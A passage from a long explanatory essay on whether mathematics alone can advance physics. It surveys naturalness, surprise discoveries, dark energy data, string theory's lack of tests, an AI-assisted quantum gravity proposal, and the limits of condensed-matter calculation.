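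The German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in her 2018 book *Lost in Math* that the expectation never had a sound basis. Calling a cancellation improbable requires knowing how probable the different values of the parameters were. Physicists can observe only one universe with one set of values, so they have no data for estimating those probabilities. She thinks physicists mistakenly treated a preference for beautiful theories as evidence.

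Naturalness has had successes, though. Gaillard and Lee used similar reasoning to estimate the charm quark's mass, because without a new particle at a low enough energy, the kaon measurements would have required an unexplained cancellation. But the same reasoning gives a value for the energy of empty space that is up to 10¹²⁰ times too large. In Bayesian terms, naturalness is a prior about the values of free parameters. Many of the best mathematical physicists of two generations shared it, and it appears to have misled them about the Higgs boson. A more powerful mind might have a better prior, but this case shows that mathematical skill alone does not provide one.

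Theorists have also proposed explanations for effects that turned out not to exist. In December 2015 the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider reported slightly more photon pairs than expected at a combined energy of 750 GeV. Theorists had written about 500 papers on possible causes of the excess by the following August, when more data showed that it was a fluke.

### Discoveries that nobody expected

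In 1936 Anderson and Seth Neddermeyer discovered the muon, a particle no theory had predicted, in cosmic rays. It is about 207 times as heavy as the electron and otherwise very similar to it. Physicists at first took it for a particle Hideki Yukawa had predicted a year earlier to explain the force inside atomic nuclei. About ten years later, experiments showed that muons hardly interact with nuclei and that Yukawa's particle was a different one, the pion.

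The first strange particles were another surprise from cosmic rays. In 1947 George Rochester and Clifford Butler, in Manchester, published two photographs, out of about 5,000 they had taken, that showed unusual forked tracks. Collisions produced the particles behind these tracks so easily that physicists would have expected them to decay about ten trillion times faster than they did. The pattern that Gell-Mann later completed depended on the discovery of these particles.

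In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that about one in 500 long-lived neutral kaons decayed in a way forbidden by a widely accepted symmetry called CP. CP symmetry means that the laws of physics stay the same if every particle becomes its antiparticle and left and right change places. Schindler describes what followed as a chain of discoveries. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa showed that a third generation of quarks would explain the result, when experimenters had evidence for only three quarks. Experimenters found the third generation's two quarks in 1977 and 1995, and other experiments confirmed the explanation in 2001. Physicists used mathematics to learn a great deal from one surprising measurement, but they had no good reason to look for a third generation before that measurement.

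The Standard Model originally treated neutrinos as having no mass. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis detected only about a third as many neutrinos from the Sun as John Bahcall had calculated, and many physicists suspected a mistake in the calculation or the experiment. The neutrinos were instead changing from one type to another on the way to Earth, which they can do only if they have mass. Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested this kind of change in the 1950s, but physicists established it only with results from Super-Kamiokande in 1998 and a Canadian detector in 2001.

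In the same year as the Super-Kamiokande result, two teams announced that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They had set out to measure how much gravity was slowing it down, but found that distant exploding stars, or supernovae, were fainter and therefore further away than expected. A few theorists were ready for this. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) describes how Joshua Frieman and a colleague began planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, when only a few dozen people signed up. After the announcement, many more people wanted to come. Einstein had put a suitable term, the cosmological constant, into his equations in 1917 for a different purpose. Theorists therefore already had a law that fitted the supernovae, but they had no way to calculate the constant's value or show that it was not zero.

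### Counting discoveries

Counts of many discoveries are a better guide than individual examples, which can easily be chosen to favour theory or experiment. In his 1997 book *Imagined Worlds*, the physicist Freeman Dyson estimated that new concepts had driven seven scientific revolutions in 500 years, and new tools about twenty. He did not use a systematic method, and his seven concept-driven revolutions include Sigmund Freud's in psychology.

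Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* explains that Dyson associated idea-driven revolutions with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and tool-driven ones with the Harvard historian Peter Galison. Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is a history of particle detectors, and Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Microwaves magnetism and machine grease a paean to tool driven science* notes the book's many illustrations of instruments and circuits. But Galison himself argues that theorists, experimenters and instrument builders have separate traditions that change at different times, so none of them always leads. Dyson, too, thought that science needs both concepts and tools.

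Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has made much larger counts. In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024) he examined 761 major discoveries, made up of all 533 that won a science Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022 and 228 from textbooks. Researchers used observation in 94 per cent of them, experiments in 75 per cent, and neither in 6 per cent. Krauss's examples of the last group include Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes and Feynman diagrams, a technique for calculating what particles do. Both are ways of working out the consequences of laws physicists already had.

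Krauss also finds that every Nobel discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument, but this is less impressive than it sounds because he counts mathematics and statistics as methods. His figures for observation are more useful, though they do not show whether a theory prompted the observation, because he counts discoveries of predicted and unexpected particles the same way.

In *Discovery tools* (2026), Krauss reports that 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries were methods or tools. The ten most productive include the particle accelerator, the laser and the electron microscope. Their inventors were usually trying to overcome a practical limit of an older tool, and often did so cheaply. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25, or $467 at 2025 prices. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 discoveries and finds reports of a lucky moment in about one in six.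 It argues that new tools made most of this luck possible. Other researchers with the same tools could have made the same discoveries.

Schindler asked more directly whether theory or observation came first. He went through the physics Nobel Prizes from 1972 to 2024 and found 33 awards for discovering a new kind of thing or a new property. In 19 cases the observation was a surprise, and in 14 a theorist had predicted it. A second person classified the discoveries independently and agreed closely with him. With only 33 cases, the numbers are consistent with an even split.

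Theory may deserve even less credit for prediction than this suggests, because the Nobel committee does not give prizes for predictions that fail. Schindler's count therefore omits proton decay, superpartners and hundreds of less famous proposals. His figures show how many important discoveries theorists predicted, but not how many of their predictions were right.

He found a median wait of 38 years for the observation when theory came first, and one year for a correct explanation when the observation came first. Faster theorists would have made little difference to the typical discovery in either group. Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold materials, was an exception and went unexplained for 46 years. But the one-year figure is probably too low, because the committee almost always waits for an explanation before giving a prize, so the figure omits most observations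 that are still unexplained. Astronomers have had evidence of dark matter, unseen material that pulls on galaxies, since the 1930s, and nobody yet knows what it is.

### Knowing where to look

Defenders of theory can reply that many of these observations would never have happened without a prediction. CERN would not have rebuilt an accelerator to look for W and Z bosons if nobody had known their approximate masses, and governments would have been less willing to pay for the Large Hadron Collider without the prediction of the Higgs boson. Theory also helped physicists recognize surprises, since Davis's neutrino count was low only in comparison with Bahcall's calculation. Many tools depend on theory as well, including the laser, which uses a process that Einstein predicted in 1917.

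Successful predictions are strong evidence that experimenters need theorists, but they do not show that theorists could do without experiments. Theorists have sometimes sent experimenters to look for the wrong thing. Masatoshi Koshiba built the Kamiokande detector mainly to search for proton decay. It found none, but in 1987 it detected neutrinos from an exploding star, and its larger successor, Super-Kamiokande, showed that neutrinos have mass. The prediction of proton decay was useful because it gave physicists a reason to build a very sensitive instrument, even though the theory behind it was wrong.

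Some of Krauss's readers have drawn a lesson for AI. *Nature*'s review of his book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026) is titled "Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools". Krenn and colleagues, for example, designed gravitational-wave detectors by computer.

### Colliders after the Higgs boson

Particle physicists no longer have a prediction as reliable as the one that guided them to the Higgs boson. With a Higgs boson of 125 GeV, the Standard Model gives valid probabilities up to energies far beyond those of any planned machine. The model cannot be complete, because it leaves out dark matter and does not explain neutrino masses. But physicists can no longer use mathematical consistency to work out the energy at which something new must appear.

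The Large Hadron Collider is shut down for an upgrade and should restart around 2030. The upgrade will produce more collisions, allowing more precise measurements of the Higgs boson, including the first good evidence on how Higgs bosons interact with one another. CERN's favoured successor is the Future Circular Collider, which would occupy a circular tunnel 91 kilometres long. Its first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs and collide electrons with positrons from the late 2040s. A second stage, perhaps in the 2070s, would collide protons at about six times the Large Hadron Collider's present energy.

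Hossenfelder opposes spending so much on a larger collider now because the arguments for new particles within its reach resemble the ones that failed last time. Supporters answer that physicists have never studied the Higgs boson closely, and that they discovered the muon and CP violation without a good reason to expect either. Both sides accept that theory cannot currently guarantee a discovery. A superintelligence would help physicists decide what to build if it could find a convincing reason to expect new particles at a particular energy.

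### Is dark energy changing?

New data may already contradict the standard theory of cosmology. Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the universe's expansion speed up, and the simplest explanation for it is Einstein's cosmological constant, whose density never changes. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, tests this explanation. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), 5,000 small robots point optical fibres at galaxies and at quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left slightly more pairs of galaxies about 490 million light years apart than at other separations. Cosmologists measure how large this distance appears at different times in the past to work out how fast the universe was expanding.

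They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. To allow for change, they use

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe compared with today. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) combined more than 14 million galaxies and quasars with supernovae and with the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The combination favoured changing dark energy by between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernovae used. Chance alone would produce a 3 sigma result about three times in a thousand, and the usual threshold for a discovery is 5 sigma.

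The evidence has since weakened slightly. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better analysis of the supernovae reduced the strongest results from around 4 sigma to between 3.2 and 3.4. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement of the distant universe and found a preference of 2.7 sigma without supernovae and 3.2 sigma with them. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), which combines 2,884 supernovae from several surveys, gives 3.1 sigma by one standard method but only a weak preference by Bayesian methods.

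Lahav and Shah cite a calculation that turns 3.2 sigma into odds of about 5 to 1 in favour of dark energy that changes over time. That is only 2.3 bits of evidence, from some of the largest astronomical surveys ever made. A cleverer analysis might find more in the same data, but a small error in any of the measurements could also have produced the result. In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one possible problem, wrongly estimated uncertainties, and still found a preference for changing dark energy. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, says in Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) that she is "very convinced". Lahav and Shah are more cautious, and point out that a similar disagreement over the clumpiness of matter has shrunk with better data.

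Neutrinos provide a separate reason to doubt the cosmological constant. If dark energy is constant, the cosmological data limit the combined mass of the three neutrinos to less than 0.048 electronvolts, but laboratory experiments require at least 0.058. If dark energy changes, the limit rises to 0.129. In favor of a constant, the average value of w is close to −1, which would be an odd coincidence if dark energy were changing.

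One recent fit has w₀ at about −0.80 and w_a at about −0.72, which puts w below −1 when the universe was less than about 73 per cent of its present size. If this is right, the density of dark energy rose for billions of years before starting to fall, which the simplest theories of changing dark energy do not allow. Theorists have proposed more complicated theories, in which dark energy interacts with dark matter or gravity differs from Einstein's theory, but Lahav and Shah warn that w₀ and w_a may not be enough to tell them apart. Choosing between them will probably also require measurements of how galaxies and clusters have grown, and new tests of gravity.

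## String theory and the lack of an experimental test

String theorists have spent half a century seeking a law that would join gravity to quantum mechanics, and no measurement has yet tested their theory directly. Cosmologists, by contrast, can collect more data to help them choose between theories of dark energy. String theorists include some of the best mathematicians in physics, so their record is a good guide to what mathematical ability can achieve without data.

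### Why string theory contains gravity

In string theory, different vibrations of a string look like different particles. Special relativity and quantum mechanics leave little freedom over where such strings can exist. In a spacetime with D dimensions, counting time as one, a string can vibrate in D − 2 independent directions, so its first vibration comes in D − 2 forms. A massless particle has exactly that many polarisations (a photon has two in our four dimensions), but a particle with mass has one more. The first vibration must therefore be massless. In the simplest version of the theory, its squared mass is proportional to

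1 − (D − 2)/24

The 1 is the energy of the vibration, and each direction contributes −1/24 through unavoidable quantum fluctuations. The total is zero only if D is 26. In the version that includes particles like the electron, the condition is 1/2 − (D − 2)/16 = 0, so D is 10.

Waves travel both ways round a closed loop of string. Each massless vibration combines one wave from each direction, so describing it takes two directions in space, as does describing the polarisation of a graviton. One of these vibrations is a massless particle of spin 2, and by Weinberg's argument any long-range force it produces must act like gravity. Theorists cannot leave this particle out, because strings with loose ends can join into loops. At first it was an embarrassment, because they were using strings to describe the strong force. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that it was the graviton.

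Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, points out that explaining a known result carries less weight than predicting a new one. This weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of string theory, that the theory predicts gravity, because physicists already knew about gravity. A better argument is that strings split and join over a small region instead of at a point, and no string theory calculation so far has produced the infinities that spoil the usual quantum theory of gravity.

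### Counting curves

Physicists observe only four of string theory's ten dimensions, so they suppose that the other six are curled up very small, usually in a shape called a Calabi–Yau space. The shape determines which particles exist. In the simplest models, for example, it fixes the number of generations of matter. The best-known Calabi–Yau space, the quintic, gives 100 generations instead of the three observed.

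Around 1990, Brian Greene and Ronen Plesser constructed pairs of Calabi–Yau spaces that look different but lead to exactly the same physics. Physicists call this mirror symmetry. Because of it, a hard calculation on one space may have an easy counterpart on its mirror.

Mathematicians had long wanted to know how many curves of each degree the quintic contains. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Schubert found that it has 2,875 straight lines, which are curves of degree 1. In 1986 Sheldon Katz counted 609,250 curves of degree 2, but curves of degree 3 were much harder to count.

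In 1991 Philip Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa, Paul Green and Linda Parkes used the mirror of the quintic to calculate how strongly certain particles interact. The answer was a series:

5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

Here q depends on the size of the quintic. The terms after the 5 come from strings that wrap around curves. Each curve of degree d adds d³ to the coefficient of qᵈ. Strings that wrap around it more than once add the same amount to the coefficients of q²ᵈ, q³ᵈ and so on. The coefficient of q² should therefore be 8 × 609,250 + 2,875, and it is. The coefficient of q³ is 27 times the number of degree-3 curves, plus 2,875, so there must be 317,206,375 of them.

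Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had used a computer program to get a different number, 2,682,549,425. That summer they found an error in the program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' answer. Mathematicians proved the general formula a few years later.

The physicists' risky prediction came true, but it was about geometry and would be just as correct in a universe without strings. Its success shows that string theorists have powerful methods for working out consequences, and that these methods are sound even where mathematicians had not yet justified them.

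### Black holes and holograms

In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking concluded that a black hole has an entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it could have. In units where entropy is the natural logarithm of that number, it is

S = A/4ℓ²

where A is the area of the black hole's surface and ℓ is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷. General relativity describes a black hole with only a few numbers, so it does not explain what the arrangements are.

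In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count them for one kind of black hole. They built it out of branes, objects to which strings can attach. If gravity is weak enough, the same ingredients do not form a black hole, and theorists can count their arrangements directly. Supersymmetry ensures that the relevant count stays the same as gravity gets stronger. For a black hole made of N₁ branes of one type, N₅ of another and n units of momentum, the entropy is approximately

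S = 2π√(N₁N₅n)

The area formula gives the same result, including the factor of a quarter, with nothing to adjust. Early calculations in loop quantum gravity, a rival theory in which areas come in discrete amounts, also gave an entropy proportional to area, but theorists had to set a free parameter to get the factor of a quarter.

Strominger and Vafa's result applies to black holes unlike those in our universe. They exist in five large dimensions, require exact supersymmetry and hold as much charge as a black hole can. The black holes astronomers observe have almost no charge, and string theorists have no equally exact count of their microscopic states. No one has measured a black hole's entropy either. Hawking's theory predicts that a black hole of the Sun's mass has a temperature of 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, so the background radiation of the universe completely hides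 its glow. Strominger and Vafa therefore tested one theory against another. The test still matters, because getting the wrong entropy would cast serious doubt on a theory of quantum gravity.

In 1997, Juan Maldacena proposed that string theory in a certain curved universe is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on that universe's boundary. Huxiu compares this to a hologram, in which a flat surface records a three-dimensional scene. Theorists have checked the equivalence in many cases, but nobody has proved it in general. Where it holds, it gives a complete definition of quantum gravity, because theorists understand the boundary theory independently.

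Maldacena's result concerns a universe with a negative cosmological constant and a boundary. Ours appears to have a positive cosmological constant, or something similar, and has no such boundary, so his result is not about our universe.

The duality has some contact with experiment. Physicists used it to calculate how easily a very hot fluid flows, and found a ratio of viscosity to entropy of 1/4π, in natural units. Colliders can briefly melt atomic nuclei into a fluid of quarks and gluons. The ratio for this fluid is roughly one to three times the calculated value, and lower than that of any ordinary liquid. But the calculation applies to a force that is similar to the strong force but simpler, and would be equally useful if particles were not strings.

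### Too many solutions

String theory seems to have an enormous number of solutions, which physicists call the landscape. String theorists once hoped for a single solution that would fix every particle's mass. A Calabi–Yau space can have hundreds of holes, and a field can pass through each of them with one of several strengths. With 500 holes and ten strengths for each, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. This is a common estimate of the number of solutions, though some others are far larger.

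It takes about 1,660 bits of evidence to pick one solution out of 10⁵⁰⁰. Known facts supply some of these. If the energy of empty space takes all values equally often, about one solution in 10¹²⁰ has a value as small as ours, which leaves 10³⁸⁰. Measuring all 26 parameters of the Standard Model to six digits would provide another 156 digits and leave about 10²²⁴. A vast number of solutions should therefore match every one of those digits by chance, so a solution that did would still have to predict something new to be impressive.

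String theorists lack calculations as well as data. In 2024 Andrei Constantin and colleagues used neural networks to calculate how strongly quarks interact with the Higgs field in one family of solutions. They estimated that their results were within about 10 per cent of the exact values, and the calculation for each shape took half a day on an ordinary processor. In 2006 Frederik Denef and Michael Douglas showed that even in a simplified landscape, finding a solution with the right cosmological constant belongs to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. A superintelligence might do much better than present methods, particularly if the landscape has some pattern that theorists have missed.

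### Reaching the Planck energy

The direct way to test string theory would be to collide particles at the Planck energy, about 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum effects of gravity become strong. Magnets keep the particles in a collider on a circular path. For a particle with momentum p in GeV and magnets with a field of B tesla, the radius in metres is

R ≈ p/(0.3B)

The Large Hadron Collider's magnets have a field of 8.33 tesla, which bends 7,000 GeV protons into a curve with a radius of about 2.8 kilometres. The actual tunnel is wider because it has straight sections. To reach the Planck energy in a head-on collision, each proton would need 6.1 × 10¹⁸ GeV. With the same magnets, the radius would be 2.4 × 10¹⁸ metres, or about 260 light years, and a proton would take 1,600 years to go round once. With magnets ten times as strong, the radius would still be 26 light years.

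Even this is too optimistic, because charged particles radiate when they follow a curve, and protons with so much energy would lose most of it long before they finished a lap. A straight accelerator would avoid that loss, but it would be roughly 40,000 light years long if it used the accelerating equipment planned for the proposed International Linear Collider, which adds about 0.03 GeV per metre. This is close to Greene's estimate that a test would take an accelerator as big as a galaxy, as reported in Economist Writing Every Day's *Will LLMs get us the Missing Data for Solving Physics?*.

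Greene also suggested that new mathematics might let physicists do more with the data they have. This version of Yudkowsky's hope depends on whether string theory has some detectable effect at energies physicists can already reach.

### Indirect tests

Traces of string theory could appear in several places. If some of the extra dimensions are much larger than the Planck length, gravity could become strong at much lower energies. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider might then create tiny black holes, but experimenters have found none. Gravity would also depart from the inverse-square law at short distances. In 2020 physicists at the University of Washington used small rotating discs to test the law down to a separation of 52 micrometres, about half the width of a human hair, and found no departure. Other theorists have suggested looking for gravitational waves from very long strings that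 the early universe might have stretched across space.

Light from distant explosions can reveal effects that are tiny on Earth. In some theories of quantum gravity, high-energy light travels slightly slower than low-energy light, by a fraction equal to its energy divided by the Planck energy. For a photon of 31 GeV, this fraction is less than 3 parts in 10¹⁸. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected such a photon from an explosion more than 7 billion light years away. The effect should have delayed it by a little over a second, allowing for the expansion of the universe, but it arrived less than a second after the first light from the explosion. This counts strongly against the simplest version of the effect.

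The Fermi result shows that physicists can sometimes probe the Planck scale without a Planck-energy collider, but it does little to test string theory because most versions of the theory do not predict the delay. In the other searches, finding a tiny black hole or a cosmic string would be strong evidence for new physics, but string theorists can explain finding nothing by saying that the extra dimensions are smaller or the strings rarer. They could also say that the missing superpartners are too heavy to have been detected, since string theory does not require them to be light.

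### Trust without tests

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid argued that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory they cannot yet test.

Dawid's best-known reason for trusting string theory without an experimental test is that physicists have searched for years without finding a good alternative. If many good alternatives existed, somebody would probably have found one. Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger later used Bayes' rule to prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a failed search for alternatives makes a theory more probable, but their theorem does not determine by how much. Physicists found no serious alternative to Newton's theory of gravity for two centuries, but the theory turned out to be wrong.

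Dawid also argues that string theory explains things it was not designed to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. Critics can reply that these successes connect one piece of theory with another and may show only that the mathematics is coherent. Finally, he argues that earlier theories in the same tradition have succeeded. His main example is the Higgs boson, which most particle physicists believed in for decades before experimenters found it. But theorists in that tradition were also confident about proton decay and light superpartners, and experimenters have found neither.

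George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Nature* in 2014 that string theorists should say what evidence would persuade them to give the theory up. They feared that accepting theories without experimental evidence would weaken public trust in science. Dawid replied that physicists have to decide which untested ideas deserve years of work, and that he was describing how they can do so sensibly, not proposing to replace experiments.

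Two books had made related complaints in 2006. In *Not Even Wrong*, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argued that string theory is too flexible to make predictions. In *The Trouble with Physics*, the physicist Lee Smolin argued that university hiring had pushed young theorists into string theory and away from its rivals. If Smolin is right, there are few alternatives partly because few people are looking for them. Joseph Polchinski, a leading string theorist, answered that physicists had chosen string theory because it produced results, and that any theory of quantum gravity is hard to test.

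Suppose, for illustration, that Dawid's three arguments were independent and each doubled the odds on string theory. Together they would provide three bits of evidence. Someone who had given string theory a 50 per cent chance of being true would now give it 89 per cent, while someone who had started at 1 per cent would reach about 7.5. Mercury's orbit gave Einstein seven times as many bits against his own earlier theory. Dawid's arguments are reasonable grounds for working on string theory, but they are too weak to settle a disagreement between people with different priors.

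### The swampland

Since 2005 Cumrun Vafa and others have looked for limits that every solution of string theory must obey. Vafa uses the name "swampland" for theories that look consistent at low energies but cannot be combined with quantum gravity. If theorists proved that one of these theories describes our universe, they would refute string theory without needing a giant collider.

Under one proposed limit, the weak gravity conjecture, any force like electromagnetism must act on some particle at least as strongly as gravity does. Two electrons repel each other about 4 × 10⁴² times as strongly as gravity attracts them. Our universe meets this condition by such a wide margin that we learn little about string theory from the result.

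A 2018 conjecture about dark energy is riskier. If V is the energy density of empty space, it requires

slope of V ≥ c × V

where the slope measures how V changes as a field changes, and c is a number near 1 in Planck units. A cosmological constant has a slope of zero, so the conjecture rules it out and dark energy has to change. At the time, observations allowed c to be no more than about 0.6, which is uncomfortably low but not clearly a contradiction. Other theorists soon noticed that the Higgs field breaks the rule, because its energy has a hilltop where V is positive and the slope is zero. Supporters then weakened the conjecture to allow hilltops.

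If DESI's evidence that dark energy is changing holds up, it will support the conjecture. It will support string theory less, because dark energy can also change in theories without strings. If the evidence disappears, many string theorists will give up the conjecture but keep string theory, since some already think string theory has solutions with a positive cosmological constant. Mathematics could make this test much stronger. If a powerful AI proved that string theory forbids a positive constant, measurements of dark energy would test string theory itself.

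In 2022 Miguel Montero, Vafa and Irene Valenzuela combined several swampland conjectures with the small observed value of dark energy. They concluded that there should be one extra dimension between about 0.1 and 10 micrometres in size. At distances shorter than that, gravity would follow an inverse-cube law. Experimenters would have to bring their test masses at least five times closer together than in the Washington experiment, and electrical forces are much harder to exclude at that separation. The conjectures could be wrong, but a laboratory might be able to check this prediction.

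### What a computer could certify

Daniel Harlow doubts a machine-checked certificate for quantum gravity partly because experiments are lacking. According to Huxiu, he also says it is not clear what the rules would be. A computer can check a proof only after someone has stated exactly what to prove, and physicists do not agree on which conditions a theory of quantum gravity must meet.

AI has already provided such a certificate for a better-understood theory. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and Huxiu reports that a panel led by the Nobel laureate David Gross reviewed the machine-checkable version and accepted it. Andreas Karch said that no physicist cared, because the proof only confirmed what they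 had long assumed. Decades of experiments supporting the theory of the strong force had justified that assumption. A similar proof for a theory of quantum gravity would be much more informative, since nobody knows whether most candidates are consistent, but more than one might turn out to be.

A month later, Altman shared a quantum theory of gravity by the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran. In *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), Chandrasekaran thanks his "OpenAI colleagues" and says he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens.

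The theory describes a causal diamond, the region containing every point a signal can pass through on its way from one event to a later one. Light cones form its edges and meet at a corner, a closed surface like a sphere. On a light cone, some of Einstein's equations become simple enough to solve exactly. Chandrasekaran solves these first, then applies quantum mechanics to what remains, mainly the two polarisations of gravitational waves and the shape of the corner. He builds larger regions by joining diamonds and adding up the possible states on the boundaries they share.

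He argues that this avoids the infinities of the usual approach, and gives an example in which a pair of gravitons appears and disappears. The amplitude is

(1/2s²) × Σ e^(−2ik/s)/k²

where i is the square root of −1, s is proportional to the corner's area divided by Newton's constant G, and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with larger k for shorter wavelengths. The terms shrink like 1/k², so the total is finite. The usual method expands in powers of G before adding up the wavelengths. The exponential then becomes 1 − 2ik/s + …, and its second term leads to the sum of 1/k, which grows without limit. On this view, at least some infinities come from the order in which theorists do the calculation. But Chandrasekaran chose the phase in this example, the factor e^(−2ik/s), and it is not the standard collision of two gravitons in which gravity's infinities first become a serious problem.

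The theory predicts that a region of limited size has a finite number of possible states, and that the area of its corner can take only certain values. The argument does not give the gaps between those values. The theory also predicts a correction to the entropy of a black hole, equal to 106/45 times the natural logarithm of the original entropy. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, this adds about 420 to an entropy of about 10⁷⁷, a difference no conceivable instrument could detect.

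The correction is still useful as a mathematical test. The string theorist Ashoke Sen calculated it in 2012 from the behaviour of gravity at low energies, so any theory that agrees with general relativity at those energies should reproduce it. Sen noted that the existing result from loop quantum gravity seemed to disagree. Chandrasekaran's theory passes the test, but so should every other correct theory of pure gravity, so the test can rule out theories but can't show which of the remaining ones is right.

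Oppenheim doubts that Chandrasekaran has a theory to test. He accepts the classical part of the work, but argues that the proof that the number of states is finite assumes its own conclusion. Chandrasekaran himself describes one estimate in that argument as a heuristic. The paper takes the central symmetry of general relativity as an axiom, and its derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs. Oppenheim had Claude agents compare the paper with 21 known obstacles to this approach. They judged that it solves one, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim did not check every detail of their verdict.

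Science and Technology Daily reports that Woit saw no substantive progress in the paper and Farmer found no new testable predictions. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper made some progress but would have attracted less attention before AI. atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a blog post that consists mostly of Claude's answers to a physicist's questions, dismisses talk of a "theory of everything" because the proposal covers gravity but not matter or any other force.

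More such proposals will probably follow, and they could change the debate over Dawid's no-alternatives argument. Human theorists have explored only a few approaches to quantum gravity, partly for the reasons Smolin gave. If AI systems searched far more widely and every consistent theory they found turned out to be string theory in another form, physicists would have much better evidence for string theory than they do now. The argument would fail if the systems found a thousand different theories instead.

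## Condensed matter and phenomena nobody derived from known equations

Unlike string theorists, condensed matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, have known the relevant law since 1926, when Erwin Schrödinger published his equation, and they can often test an idea in the laboratory within months. They need mathematics only to work out the law's consequences. Yet experimenters discovered most of the strange states of matter before any theorist predicted them, even though this is the field where calculation should most easily replace measurement.

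### The size of the calculation

An electron's spin can point up or down, and quantum mechanics describes it with two numbers, one for each state. Two spins have four joint states, three have eight and N have 2ᴺ, and a full description needs a number for each. At 16 bytes per number, 30 spins take up 17 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and 50 take up 18 million gigabytes. A grain of salt contains about 10¹⁸ atoms, but even for 300 spins the list would have 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, too many for any computer to store.

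A list with 2³⁰⁰ entries rules out the most direct calculation, but physicists rarely need the whole list. In many materials, each particle's state is closely tied only to those of its neighbours, and a much shorter description is nearly exact. Another shortcut, density functional theory, replaces the list with the density of electrons at each point in space. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density is enough, in principle, to determine the electrons' lowest energy. But nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so physicists use approximate ones. These work well for many metals but badly for materials in which electrons strongly repel one another.

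### "More is different"

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys a few basic laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the world from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen slips through the triangle and back about 30 billion times a second. The exact solution for an undisturbed molecule is an equal mixture of the two orientations, so the molecule has no top or bottom. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never turns inside out. Chemists treat it as having a fixed shape, which is right in practice but is not what the exact solution would suggest.

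Anderson's general term for this is broken symmetry, meaning that a large object has less symmetry than the laws it obeys. For instance, the laws are the same at every point in space, but the atoms in a crystal sit at particular points. A theorist who knows only the laws has to guess which symmetry will break.

*The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000) goes further, pointing out that physicists can solve the Schrödinger equation accurately for only about ten particles. For larger systems, they use approximations they have learned to choose by comparing results with experiments. These approximations are least reliable for unprecedented behaviour, where a prediction would be most valuable. Laughlin and Pines conclude that someone "locked in a room" with the equation could not work out the rules for large systems without experiments.

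The usual reply is that this limits what people can calculate, not what follows from the equation, so a mind with better methods could still deduce every state of matter. Anderson could agree, since he accepted that the basic laws govern everything, but Laughlin and Pines say that in some cases no deductive link exists. A theorem that Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 gives them limited support. It shows that no general procedure can tell, for every possible set of forces between particles on an infinite grid, whether exciting the system takes some minimum energy. But the proof required inventing extremely complicated forces, and for any finite grid a long enough calculation would give the answer.

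Laughlin and Pines also argue that it is hard to infer underlying laws from large-scale behavior. Sound travels through all crystals in much the same way, so measuring it reveals little about their atoms. If the Standard Model is a similar large-scale summary of a deeper law, which they think possible, experiments at reachable energies may reveal almost nothing about that law. Yudkowsky's hope of finding more physics in existing data would then fail for quantum gravity, however good the analysis.

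### Forty-six years without an explanation

In 1911 the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found that mercury loses all its electrical resistance at about 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). According to *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010), he was motivated partly by Lord Kelvin's mistaken argument that resistance becomes infinite in extreme cold.

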